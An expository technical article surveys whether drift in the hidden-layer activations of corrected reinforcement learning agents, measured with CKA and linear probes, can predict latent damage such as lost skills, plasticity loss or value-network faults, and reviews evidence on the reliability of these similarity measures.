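# Internal representation drift in corrected reinforcement learning agents as a warning of latent damage

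## Corrections to a trained agent and the damage they can hide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When a trained program turns out to have a fault, engineers usually correct it, test it and put it back to work rather than train a new one from scratch. A corrected program can pass those tests even though the correction has done harm that appears only when the program learns something further or meets new conditions. Because these programs run on neural networks, researchers can compare the activity inside a network before and after a correction. It is an open question whether changes in that activity can reveal the harm before any test does.

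### The agent and its networks

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives back a number, the reward. For a robot arm the state might list the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, an action drives the motors, and a reward arrives when the arm finishes its job. A rule that maps states to actions is a policy. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for a little less:

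G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A test of average return runs the agent for many episodes and takes the mean of their returns.

Many agents have two neural networks. The policy network, or actor, maps a state to action probabilities. The value network, or critic, estimates the expected future reward from a state or from taking a particular action in that state. The usual notation for the second estimate is Q(s, a). Training pushes the policy network towards actions with high value estimates. After training, the policy network can often run without the value network.

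Each network has hidden layers between its input and its output. These layers consist of simple units, each of which computes one number, called an activation, from the layer before. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms using networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, so every state produced 256 activations per layer. A representation is one layer's activations over a set of states. Engineers can save a fixed set of states (the reference states) before a correction and later run both the original and corrected agents on it. Any difference between the two sets of activations is representation drift, which can occur whether or not the agent's actions change.

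### Kinds of correction

A correction is any change made to a trained agent in order to remove a fault. Fine-tuning continues the agent's training on new data or a new task.

Policy repair changes an agent so that it succeeds from starting states where it used to fail. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen, and whose repair for the kitchen may break the trip from the living room. Some repairs patch only the network's outputs, leaving the weights, and therefore the hidden activations, unchanged. Representation drift can reveal nothing about these repairs.

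Unlearning removes the influence of particular experience. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it. They train the agent to perform badly there while keeping its value estimates steady in all other environments. Nobody can check every state in those other environments, so in practice the method keeps the estimates steady on a sample of them.

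A direct weight edit changes chosen weights without training. For example, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tested whether rolling back a small selection of a model's weights would recover the accuracy in mathematics it had lost after training on several domains in turn.

### How damage escapes a test of average return

Wołczyk and colleagues simulated a robot arm that could lift an object out of an open drawer and put it in its place, but could not open the drawer. During fine-tuning, the arm lost the lifting skill before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to regain it. Suppose engineers fine-tuned such an arm but, to save time, ended each trial as soon as the drawer opened. Tests on the same trials would show a great improvement, but they would not reveal any loss of the lifting skill, because the agent would no longer visit the states where it uses that skill.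 *AeroRSI*, on drone navigation, describes a related hazard, in which a policy trained only on repairs carries their frequent turns over into the rest of the flight (*AeroRSI*, 2026).

A test on the full task can mislead too. Suppose the engineers award one point for opening the drawer and one for placing the object. Before the correction, the arm opens the drawer in 10% of trials and then places the object in 90% of those trials, for an average of 0.19. Afterwards, it opens the drawer in 60% of trials and never places the object, for an average of 0.60. As these invented figures show, average return can triple while a skill disappears. Starting some trials with the drawer already open would reveal the loss, so damage of this kind is latent only relative to the tests that someone thought to run.

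Such a trial would not detect a loss of plasticity, the ability of a network to learn new targets with further training. The corrected arm might open drawers and lift objects well, yet barely improve when its owners install a cabinet with sliding doors a year later and fine-tune it again. *AltNet* (2025) counts a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than that of a freshly initialised network. Return measures only how well the present weights perform, so it cannot show how they will respond to further updates.

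An agent can perform well on its current task while losing plasticity, the ability to learn from further training. One suspected mechanism is that some units in its network become dormant, with activations near zero on every input. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these units receive no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust weights. If the remaining units are enough for the current task, the dormant ones don't lower performance on it, but they are of no use to later training. Researchers still dispute how much of the loss dormant units account for. Later failures can also have causes other than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest settings,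 instability in learning value estimates did more harm than a gradual loss of plasticity. They also found that the loss was most pronounced early in training, so it is unclear how much a late correction would add.

The arm might instead keep all its skills but be so fragile that a small further change to its weights destroys them. Nisioti and colleagues measure this fragility by adding random noise to each layer of a policy network, in proportion to the size of that layer's weights, and checking whether the noisy copy still solves the task. The network's neighbourhood width is the noise level at which half the copies fail. Two arms with equal average return could have very different widths, and a minor update to suit a new gripper might then destroy the skills of only one.

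Real training updates are not random noise, so width is only a proxy for what the next round of fine-tuning will do. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) comes closer to the practical case. It evaluated policies at every update as they learned to imitate demonstrations. Reward swung sharply from one update to the next while the imitation error moved by less than 1% of its range, and good and bad policies lay very close together along the directions that training takes. Both results concern ordinary training, and neither compares an agent's fragility before and after a correction, so it remains a guess that corrections make agents more fragile.

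### Faults in the value network

A corrected agent that acts using only its policy network can have a badly wrong value network without its actions showing it. When Wołczyk and colleagues protected the arm's old skills, they applied their safeguards only to the policy network, reasoning that forgetting in the value network does not directly affect performance. They acknowledged that preserving the value network might make later re-training more efficient.

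Errors in the value network can make the policy worse once training resumes. Suppose the arm's usual grasp earns 0.8, but the value network estimates 0.2. If the arm tries a clumsier grasp that earns 0.5, and the value network learns this value, the clumsier grasp will have the higher estimate. Training then moves the policy network towards it and away from the better grasp.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found this pattern in agents that had first trained on a fixed dataset and then began to practise live. On a pick-and-place task, agents from four training methods started live practice with a normalised return of about 0.5. Three of them improved slowly. The fourth, trained with conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps value estimates low for actions missing from the data, lost its initial policy and needed a long stretch of practice to regain its starting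 performance. Its recovery coincided with a rise in its value estimates to a realistic range. Nakamoto and colleagues proposed a small change that stops training from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, and it outperformed the best existing methods on 9 of 11 tasks. That is fair evidence that the scale of the estimates was causing the loss. The pick-and-place result also shows that equal return at the start is a poor predictor of what further training will do.

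Other experiments change the value network more drastically. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, kept only a pre-trained policy network, gave it a new value network and trained the pair briefly on stored data before live practice. These agents matched or beat those with an inherited value network. On one robotic puzzle, one method's success rate reached about 0.7 with the new value network, against less than 0.4 with the inherited one. The policy networks in that comparison had also been trained differently, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared agents with identical policy networks on six manipulation tasks and found that pre-training the value network helped little and in several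 tasks did harm. However, their agents also use the value network to choose among candidate actions while running, so its faults would have affected their behaviour.

*Policy Decorator* (2024) attributes some fine-tuning failures to starting with a randomly initialised value network. Its noisy guidance leads the policy network away from a good starting point, and where rewards are rare the policy network may never recover. The two camps disagree about the remedy but agree that the state of the value network matters when training resumes. All these agents were moving from pre-training to further practice, and none had been repaired. A correction that leaves the value network mismatched with the policy network would plausibly cause the same problem, but this is an inference and applies only to agents with a separate policy network. Ye and colleagues describe agents that choose actions directly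 from Q(s, a), so a fault in the estimates can be visible in their behaviour straight away.

### The warning claim

The idea that drift gives warning of latent damage can be tested by checking whether, among corrected agents, measured internal change predicts later degradation better than behavioural tests run at the same time.

To test it, someone would take many corrected agents and record two things about each directly after the correction: the drift D on the reference states, and the scores B on a set of behavioural tests. They would then put every agent through the same further training or the same change of conditions, and record the degradation H, meaning how much worse the corrected agent fares than the original agent does under identical treatment. The claim holds if forecasts of H from drift have a smaller average error than forecasts from test scores:

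E[(H − f(D))²] < E[(H − g(B))²]

The forecasting rules f and g must be derived from one group of agents and tested on another. If heavily drifted agents later do no worse than lightly drifted ones, the claim is false. An engineer who can measure both B and D might accept the weaker claim that D improves a forecast already based on B.

The result depends heavily on what B and H include. Weak tests would make drift look more useful than it is, so B should include trials that begin with the drawer open. H should exclude temporary disturbances. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) describes agents whose performance dips at the start of fine-tuning and recovers quickly, and it argues that recovery would be slower if the dip had destroyed all the earlier knowledge. No published study appears to have run the full comparison on corrected agents.

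This claim is stronger than two others that resemble it. The first is that drift exists, which is close to a truism, since almost any change to a network's weights alters its activations, whether the correction is harmful or not. The second is that drift accompanies degradation. This is more informative, but a signal that appears only as performance falls has no lead time, the interval between an internal signal and the first visible fall in behaviour. The drift may also be a by-product of whatever is causing the harm. Research on plasticity has already met this difficulty. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many metrics correlate with the loss of plasticity, while its causal mechanisms remain unclear. Nisioti and colleagues found that one such correlation does not always hold. In agents trained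 by gradient descent, lost plasticity is often accompanied by weights that have moved far from their starting values, but when these researchers trained networks by an evolutionary method, the weights also moved far and the networks kept learning.

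## CKA, frozen probes and how far they have been validated

To test whether drift predicts later harm, engineers first need a numerical measure of drift. They run both agents on the saved reference states with learning switched off and record the activations of every hidden layer in the policy network and, if there is one, the value network. Each layer gives two tables, X for the original agent and Y for the corrected one, with a column for each unit and a row for each state, in the same order in both tables. Many agents rescale their inputs using running averages that change during training, so the engineers should save the raw states and let each agent apply its own rescaling.

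Subtracting X from Y can raise a false alarm because the units in a layer have no fixed order. If two units exchange all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, but two columns of its table change places. This is less of a worry for the two versions of a corrected agent, which share a starting point, than for two agents trained separately. However, long fine-tuning can still spread the same information over different units.

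### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided this problem by comparing states instead of units. For each network, they measure how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then check how well the two networks' patterns of similarity agree. If both versions of the robot arm produce similar activations for all states with an open drawer, and quite different ones for states with a closed drawer, the patterns match in that respect, whichever units are responsible. The resulting score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Statisticians have known its commonly used linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient.

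The engineers first centre each column by subtracting its mean over the reference states. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX pairs one unit of the corrected agent with one unit of the original and, apart from a factor for the number of states, equals their covariance. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result so that a representation compared with itself scores 1. A score of 0 means that no unit in one version varies linearly with any unit in the other. The link with pairs of states comes from an identity:

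‖YᵀX‖² = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

The entry (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the original agent's activations for states i and j, which measures how similar they are. Other similarity functions can replace the dot product, but Kornblith's group found that the RBF kernel, a common alternative, gave similar results in most experiments.

Adding a constant to a unit's activations leaves the score at exactly 1, because centring removes the constant. So does multiplying every activation in the layer by the same factor, or rotating the representation, which here covers any reordering or mixing of units that preserves the distances between states. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be unaffected by rotation because reordering the units is harmless and because, in simple cases, gradient descent learns in the same way from rotated inputs. They did not want it to be unaffected by every invertible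 linear change, such as stretching one direction and squeezing another, because training depends on those relative scales. They also proved that a measure unaffected by all such changes gives the same result for any two representations with as many independent directions as there are examples, so it could be useless with 256 units and 200 reference states.

*POUR* (2025), a study of unlearning, defends CKA on similar grounds. An unlearning update may shrink or expand all features together, and the score rightly does not change when it does. *POUR* also proves that a slightly uneven stretch, of size ε, changes the score only by an amount of order ε. This stability is useful for discounting harmless noise from training, but less so for finding small changes that matter.

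### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe is a simple decoder that reads one fact from a layer's activations. To test whether the original arm's network encodes that the gripper is holding something, an engineer labels each reference state 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. She then fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b predicts the label from x, the activations for that state. She measures the probe's accuracy on states left out of the fitting. For the frozen result, she applies the same w and b to the corrected agent's activations. For the retrained result, she fits a new w and b to those activations, using the same states and the same amount of fitting.

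Two invented examples show why she needs the probes as well as CKA. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units. The first tracks the arm's position and has a standard deviation of 10. The second registers whether the gripper is holding an object and has a standard deviation of 1. The correction silences the second unit. The variances were 100 and 1, the number of states cancels, and the score is

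CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

Accuracy at decoding the grip signal nevertheless falls to chance, and retraining the decoder cannot help because the layer no longer contains the signal. CKA weights by squared variance, so a tenfold difference in standard deviation becomes a ten-thousandfold difference in weight.

Now suppose the two units are independent and have equal variance. One registers an open drawer and the other a held object, and the correction makes them swap places. YᵀX then has two non-zero entries of equal size, and CKA is exactly 1. The frozen drawer probe now reads the grip signal and does no better than chance, while a retrained probe succeeds by using the drawer signal in its new place. The swap does no harm if the next layer's weights have swapped too, because the agent then acts exactly as before. Otherwise, the agent treats a held object as an open drawer.

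The possible combinations of results are easiest to read side by side.

| CKA | Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Works | Works | The information is still there in its old form |
| High | Fails | Works | The information has moved, as in the swap, or its average level has shifted |
| High | Fails | Fails | The information has gone, but it accounted for little of the variance |
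| Low | Works | Works | Much else has changed, or a few extreme states dominate the score |
| Low | Fails | Works | The layer has reorganised and the information survives in a new form |
| Low | Fails | Fails | The information has gone along with much else |
| Either | Works | Fails | The measurement is faulty: the retrained probe could have copied the frozen one, so it probably had too few states or a poor fit |

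None of these results proves latent damage. An unlearning method may be designed to destroy the information, and a policy network may never have used that information. A frozen probe can also fail because the agent now stores the same fact in a different way.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a theoretical paper from 2026, defines functional similarity relative to a family of decoders, since a large network may extract a fact that a linear decoder can't. The result of a retrained probe therefore depends on the kind of probe used. A linear probe is a sensible default for the last hidden layer, because the output usually depends on a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The paper also argues that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, but not necessary. A high CKA score still doesn't establish functional similarity,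 because full representational similarity in the paper's theory corresponds to being able to reconstruct the input equally well from both representations. The layer with the silenced grip unit would fail that test despite its CKA score of 0.99995.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, ran a comparison similar to the frozen and retrained one. They fine-tuned three language models on twelve tasks and used CKA to compare layers. In two of the models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers closely resembled one another. They then bypassed the top layers and fed an earlier layer's activations directly into the output head, the small decoder that produces the answer, either leaving the head unchanged or training it further. On a task about restaurant and shop reviews, RoBERTa scored 95.5 with four layers skipped and an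 unchanged head, against 96.1 for the full model. In the third model, ELECTRA, the later layers had little in common, and the unchanged head performed extremely poorly for almost any number of skipped layers.

So a high CKA score did go with a decoder that transferred, at least between layers of one network. When Phang and colleagues compared fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models with the originals, the early layers stayed similar, while the late ones were largely unlike any layer of the original. These models had learned their tasks well, so a large drop in CKA near the output is an ordinary result of successful fine-tuning. A warning system that treated every such drop as damage would wrongly flag most successful corrections.

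### Which states to compare

The choice of reference states determines which changes the engineers can detect. For the arm whose fine-tuning trials ended as soon as the drawer opened, states from the original agent's runs include the lifting stage, so comparing the original and corrected agents on those states could reveal changes to the old skill. The same states are much less useful for assessing the handle-pulling that the correction was supposed to teach.

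The engineers can collect those handle-pulling states only after the correction, as a second set taken from the corrected agent's own runs. Large drift on this set may simply reflect the new skill. Running each agent on its own states and comparing the results would also be a mistake, because the difference would mix changes in the network with changes in where the arm goes.

To study distribution shift, engineers need states that neither agent has visited. They can set up a simulator with the drawer half open and the object on its side, or add noise to the sensors. Drift on these states is the most relevant to future conditions but also the hardest to interpret, because the original agent never learned to handle them and a departure from its activations could be an improvement.

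Pooling all these states into one score can hide a local loss. Suppose one unit varies throughout the reference set with a variance of 1. A second unit is active only when the object is in the gripper, which is true of 2% of the states, and there it takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, so its variance over the whole set is 0.02. If the correction silences the second unit, CKA on the full set is 1/√(1 + 0.02²), or 0.9998. On the gripper states alone, both units have a variance of 1, and CKA is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Engineers who group the reference states by situation and score each group separately would catch this loss. They should also draw states from many episodes, because consecutive states in one episode are nearly identical.

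### Probe targets and the raw-input baseline

For a policy network, good probe targets are facts the agent needs to act well, such as whether the gripper is holding the object or how far the gripper is from the handle. Probing for the agent's next action is less useful near the output, where it mostly repeats a behavioural test.

A value network needs other targets because it predicts reward. An engineer might probe for the distance to the goal, or for whether the original agent went on to succeed from that state. Targets based on later success can cause false alarms. If the correction makes the agent better at opening drawers, a state that used to lead to failure now leads to success, and a healthy value network should represent it differently, which would make the frozen probe fail. Physical facts about the state don't have this problem. If the value network takes an action as well as a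 state, the engineers must save actions with the reference states and feed the same pairs to both versions.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison to a probe trained on the raw input. Researchers trained a transformer of about 5 million weights for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering resources and crafting tools. They then trained linear probes to predict from the agent's activations which goals it might be pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but probes trained on only the raw observation did just as well, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make the best next move obvious. The researchers concluded that the agent did not linearly represent those goals. Pushing its activations along the probes' directions also did not make it pursue other goals.

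The same problem arises when probing the agent controlling a robot arm if its state already lists the drawer's position. A retrained probe could recover that position from almost any network that passes its input along, damaged or not. The table's retrained column is therefore informative only if the probe on the original agent outperformed a probe on the raw state. Targets that require some calculation, such as whether the arm can reach the object before the trial ends, are more likely to pass that check.

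In a second experiment, the Craftax team fine-tuned copies of the agent on altered rewards, including one given only for killing cows, and transplanted some of the fine-tuned weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, made the original perform as well as the fine-tuned copy on the new reward. A very small edit can therefore redirect an agent even when goal probes have found nothing in it beyond what the observation contains. The experiment examined weights and returns, so it does not show how far the activations moved.

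### Too few states inflate CKA

The standard formula gives misleadingly high scores when a layer has many units and the engineers have saved few states. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers with N rows and P₁ and P₂ columns:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N+1)P₁)(P₂² + (N+1)P₂))

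Two versions of the same agent have layers of equal width P, so the expression reduces to P / (P + N + 1), where N is the number of reference states. For the 256-unit layers that Wołczyk and colleagues used, two unrelated representations would score 0.72 with 100 reference states, 0.20 with 1,000 and about 0.02 with 10,000. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions than there are units, which makes the effect smaller, but an engineer who reads 0.72 as "mostly preserved" could still be badly wrong.

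The inflation comes from the diagonal of XXᵀ, which compares each state with itself. Those entries are squared lengths and always positive, so they raise the similarity score even when the other entries don't match. The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring. Its scores can run from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about 0. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while the debiased version correctly showed no similarity.

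They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the order of the pictures in the brain data, which destroys any real correspondence. Standard CKA was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one for brain scans, and no different for magnetic recordings. The debiased score was positive only for the scans in their correct order. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the warning about spurious similarity and adds that sampling only some of a network's neurons distorts CKA too.

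Comparing versions of one agent on one set of states is easier because the layer widths match. The inflation still compresses the scores into a narrow range near the top of the scale and makes a wide layer look more stable than a narrow one. The debiased formula takes little extra computation, and shuffling the rows of Y is a quick way to check whether a score reflects anything about particular states.

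### Whether the scores track changes in function

A correctly calculated similarity score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging a similarity measure by whether it responds to changes that affect what a network can do and does not respond to changes that don't.

For the first requirement, they deleted principal components, the independent directions of variation, from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted the damage as detected when the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. CKA crossed that threshold only after 97% of the components had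 been deleted, by which time the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

Two other measures did better. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It crossed its threshold when about 85% of the components had been removed and accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which matches directions in the two representations and gives less weight to their size, crossed its threshold when about 55% had been removed and accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA did poorly on the second requirement, because differences between random starting points obscured even large differences between layers.

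The invented arm with the silenced grip unit shows why Procrustes has an advantage. The scaled Procrustes distance runs from 0 to 2, and for this arm it is 2 − 2 × 10/√101, or about 0.01. That is roughly 0.5% of its range, whereas CKA moved by only 0.005% of its own. The Procrustes distance depends on the singular values, which measure how much the representation varies in each direction, while CKA depends on their squares and so gives the largest directions more weight. Even so, a 0.5% change would alarm few engineers.

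Ding and colleagues then ran a broader trial. In each of several collections of networks, they chose the best performer as the reference. They measured how far every other network's representation was from the reference's and how much worse that network performed. A rank correlation of 1 between the two measures would mean that the more distant network always performed worse, and 0 would mean no relation.

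| What differed between the networks | How performance was measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting point | Probe for film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting point | Probe for film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in pre-training and fine-tuning | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
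| Random seeds in pre-training and fine-tuning | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Random seed in training, image networks | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | not computed |

The result for misleading sentence pairs is the most relevant of these experiments' findings to the claim that drift can warn of latent damage. The 100 models all started from the same pre-trained BERT and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on pairs chosen to mislead them ranged from zero to nearly 60%. The researchers compared representations on ordinary sentences only, yet the distances still gave some information about the models' weakness on misleading pairs. For corrected agents, this suggests that reference states from familiar conditions could sometimes expose a fault that appears only in unfamiliar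 ones.

However, the choice of reference weakens this evidence. The reference was the model that had done best on the misleading pairs, so the comparison already used the hidden result. An engineer has only the original agent, which may not be the best in future conditions. The relation also almost disappeared when both pre-training and fine-tuning varied, or when the test used corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracies may have varied too little in those tests, or that two sources of variation were harder to account for at once.

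*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied networks that label the contents of images pixel by pixel, comparing each network before and after it learned new classes. The networks learned these classes under EWC and MAS, two methods that discourage changes to important weights. The experiment used both CKA and stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer and tests how well the hybrid works. In the later part of the network, CKA showed only a minor change, while stitching showed a severe loss of functional similarity. A correction that restrains changes to an agent's weights could plausibly produce the same misleadingly reassuring CKA score.

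Other comparisons with stitching also make CKA scores hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that the scores have no intuitive meaning. In its tests on image networks, a version of CKA computed on specially altered images could differ greatly from the functional similarity measured by stitching. There is no general basis for treating a score of 0.9 as safe and 0.7 as unsafe.

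### Changing the score without changing the function

CKA can also fall when nothing important has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, left a fraction ρ of the points where they were and moved the rest a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, the linear CKA between the original set and the altered copy approaches

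(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √d

Here x is a point in the original centred set, and d measures how many directions the set effectively varies in. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement, the network's output doesn't change.

The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving one point away from the others is equivalent, after centring, to moving the others away from it. Take 10,000 reference states, an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre, and d = 16. The limit is then about 1/9,999 × 1 × 4, or 0.0004. If the corrected agent produces an enormous activation in one state, the score could therefore fall from 1 almost to 0 while the other 9,999 activations stay the same. Davari and colleagues confirmed this effect in an image classifier's activations, although a single point had to move a long way. Moving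 a whole class lowered CKA over a shorter distance. CKA dropped to about 0 even though the same linear classifier could sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

High CKA scores can also mislead. The same team compared a properly trained image network with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. Their early layers had fairly high CKA scores, but the filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful.

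In one experiment they trained a network to produce CKA scores of their choosing. One term in the training loss kept its outputs close to the original network's, and another pushed the CKA scores between its layers towards a target. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers and 85.4% after they lowered it. They could also make a chart of the scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. One of the altered networks had moved a group of points from a single class far away from the rest, much as their theorem would suggest.

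These were similarities between layers of one network, and the training was designed to change them. Ordinary repairs aren't designed to change a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. They advise more caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, and recommend using several measures together. Similar caution would apply to a correction method that penalises changes in the activations on the reference states. It could raise CKA on those states without protecting anything else, so engineers would need to test it on a separate set of states that the method had never used.

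### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, noted that researchers had proposed dozens of similarity measures but had seldom checked them against how networks behave. The largest check so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy and in individual predictions between networks that vary only in their random seed. The other four use networks or layers that should differ by design. In one, a measure must distinguish networks trained on data with a planted shortcut, a feature that gives away the answer, from networks trained without a reliable one.

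CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure did well in all three fields. The detailed results for one network in each field are more useful for judging a warning signal. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.27 for the graph network, −0.06 for the language network and 0.36 for the image network, and only the last was statistically significant. Its correlations with differences in predicted probabilities were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.30, in the same order, and all were significant. If this pattern held for agents, CKA would be a better guide to whether a corrected agent acts differently in particular states than to whether it performs worse.

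The shortcut test comes closer to latent damage, since a network that relies on a shortcut can do well until the shortcut disappears. CKA separated the groups perfectly in the graph and image examples, with a score of 1.00. In the language example it scored only 0.38, while three measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours reached 0.64. A measure that works in one setting can also fail in another. The 2023 survey describes a study in which a measure called GULP tracked function better than CKA, but in these three examples from Klabunde and colleagues, GULP's correlations with accuracy differences were −0.27, −0.36 and 0.02.

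Other recent work supports choosing the measure to suit the purpose. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures with stricter rules for aligning two representations separate families of models better than looser ones. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that measures often give conflicting results and that combining complementary ones separates models more reliably. Families of models differ from each other much more than two versions of one agent do, so neither result shows which measure is best for detecting a bad correction.

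Khandait and Gerken (2026) modified CKA in *From Layers to Networks*. They convert the table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk between those inputs. Taking several steps brings out coarser structure in the data. Multiplying the tables from several layers combines them, so that one score can compare whole networks instead of single layers. They report the best results to date on several parts of the ReSi benchmark and on a benchmark from Ding's group involving unfamiliar data. A single score for a whole policy network would be convenient, but it might average away a loss confined to one layer.

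ReSi contains only classifiers, and the networks in Ding's trial processed text or images, so these results don't establish how well any measure tracks an agent's return. Researchers already use CKA on reinforcement learning agents, though. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) used it to compare several agents with a deep Q-network, which chooses actions from learned value estimates. The paper warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. That problem doesn't arise when a correction leaves the architecture unchanged, but even then the link between the CKA score and later performance remains untested.

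## Theory: how activations can change while behaviour stays the same

Similarity scores track performance so loosely partly because a network's weights can change a great deal without altering its outputs. The smallest network with a hidden layer multiplies an input x by a weight w₁ to get its only activation, then multiplies that activation by a second weight w₂ to get its output, w₂w₁x. The weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all give the output x, but their activations are x, 2x and 10x respectively.

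Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the incoming weights of the hidden layer and W₂ holds the readout weights that turn its activations into outputs. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The activations can also vary when the inputs contain information that the task doesn't need, because the first layer can pass it on as long as the readout weights cancel it.

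A task's solution manifold is the set of all weights that solve it equally well. Across most of this set, the activations can take almost any arrangement. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues took a task of classifying items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy and chose a solution whose activations formed the shape of an elephant.

Some solutions are much more constrained. If the activations and readout weights are together as small as the task allows, the activations can still rotate or reflect, but the training data alone determines the pattern of similarities between inputs. The same is true of solutions with the smallest possible weights, although their pattern is different. CKA compares these patterns, so two solutions of the same minimal kind always score 1 on the training data.

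### A decoder that fails while the function stays constant

Braun and colleagues simulated random walks along the solution manifold to see how this freedom affects a decoder. The network had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and was trained on four examples. In one kind of walk, they added a little noise to both weight matrices at each step, then used gradient descent to return to a perfect solution. In the walks among minimal solutions, they gradually rotated the activations and adjusted the readout weights to match. They fitted a linear decoder to the activations at the start and applied it unchanged for 100 steps. The decoder's error rose rapidly, although the network performed equally well on its training examples throughout.

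That decoder was a frozen probe, and it failed because its weights stayed fixed while the network's own readout weights moved with the activations. A retrained probe would have succeeded at every step, since the network's current readout weights are a working linear decoder. During the walks among minimal solutions, the similarity pattern never changed, so CKA would have stayed at 1 while the frozen probe failed. An alarm that relied only on a frozen probe could therefore go off for harmless corrections.

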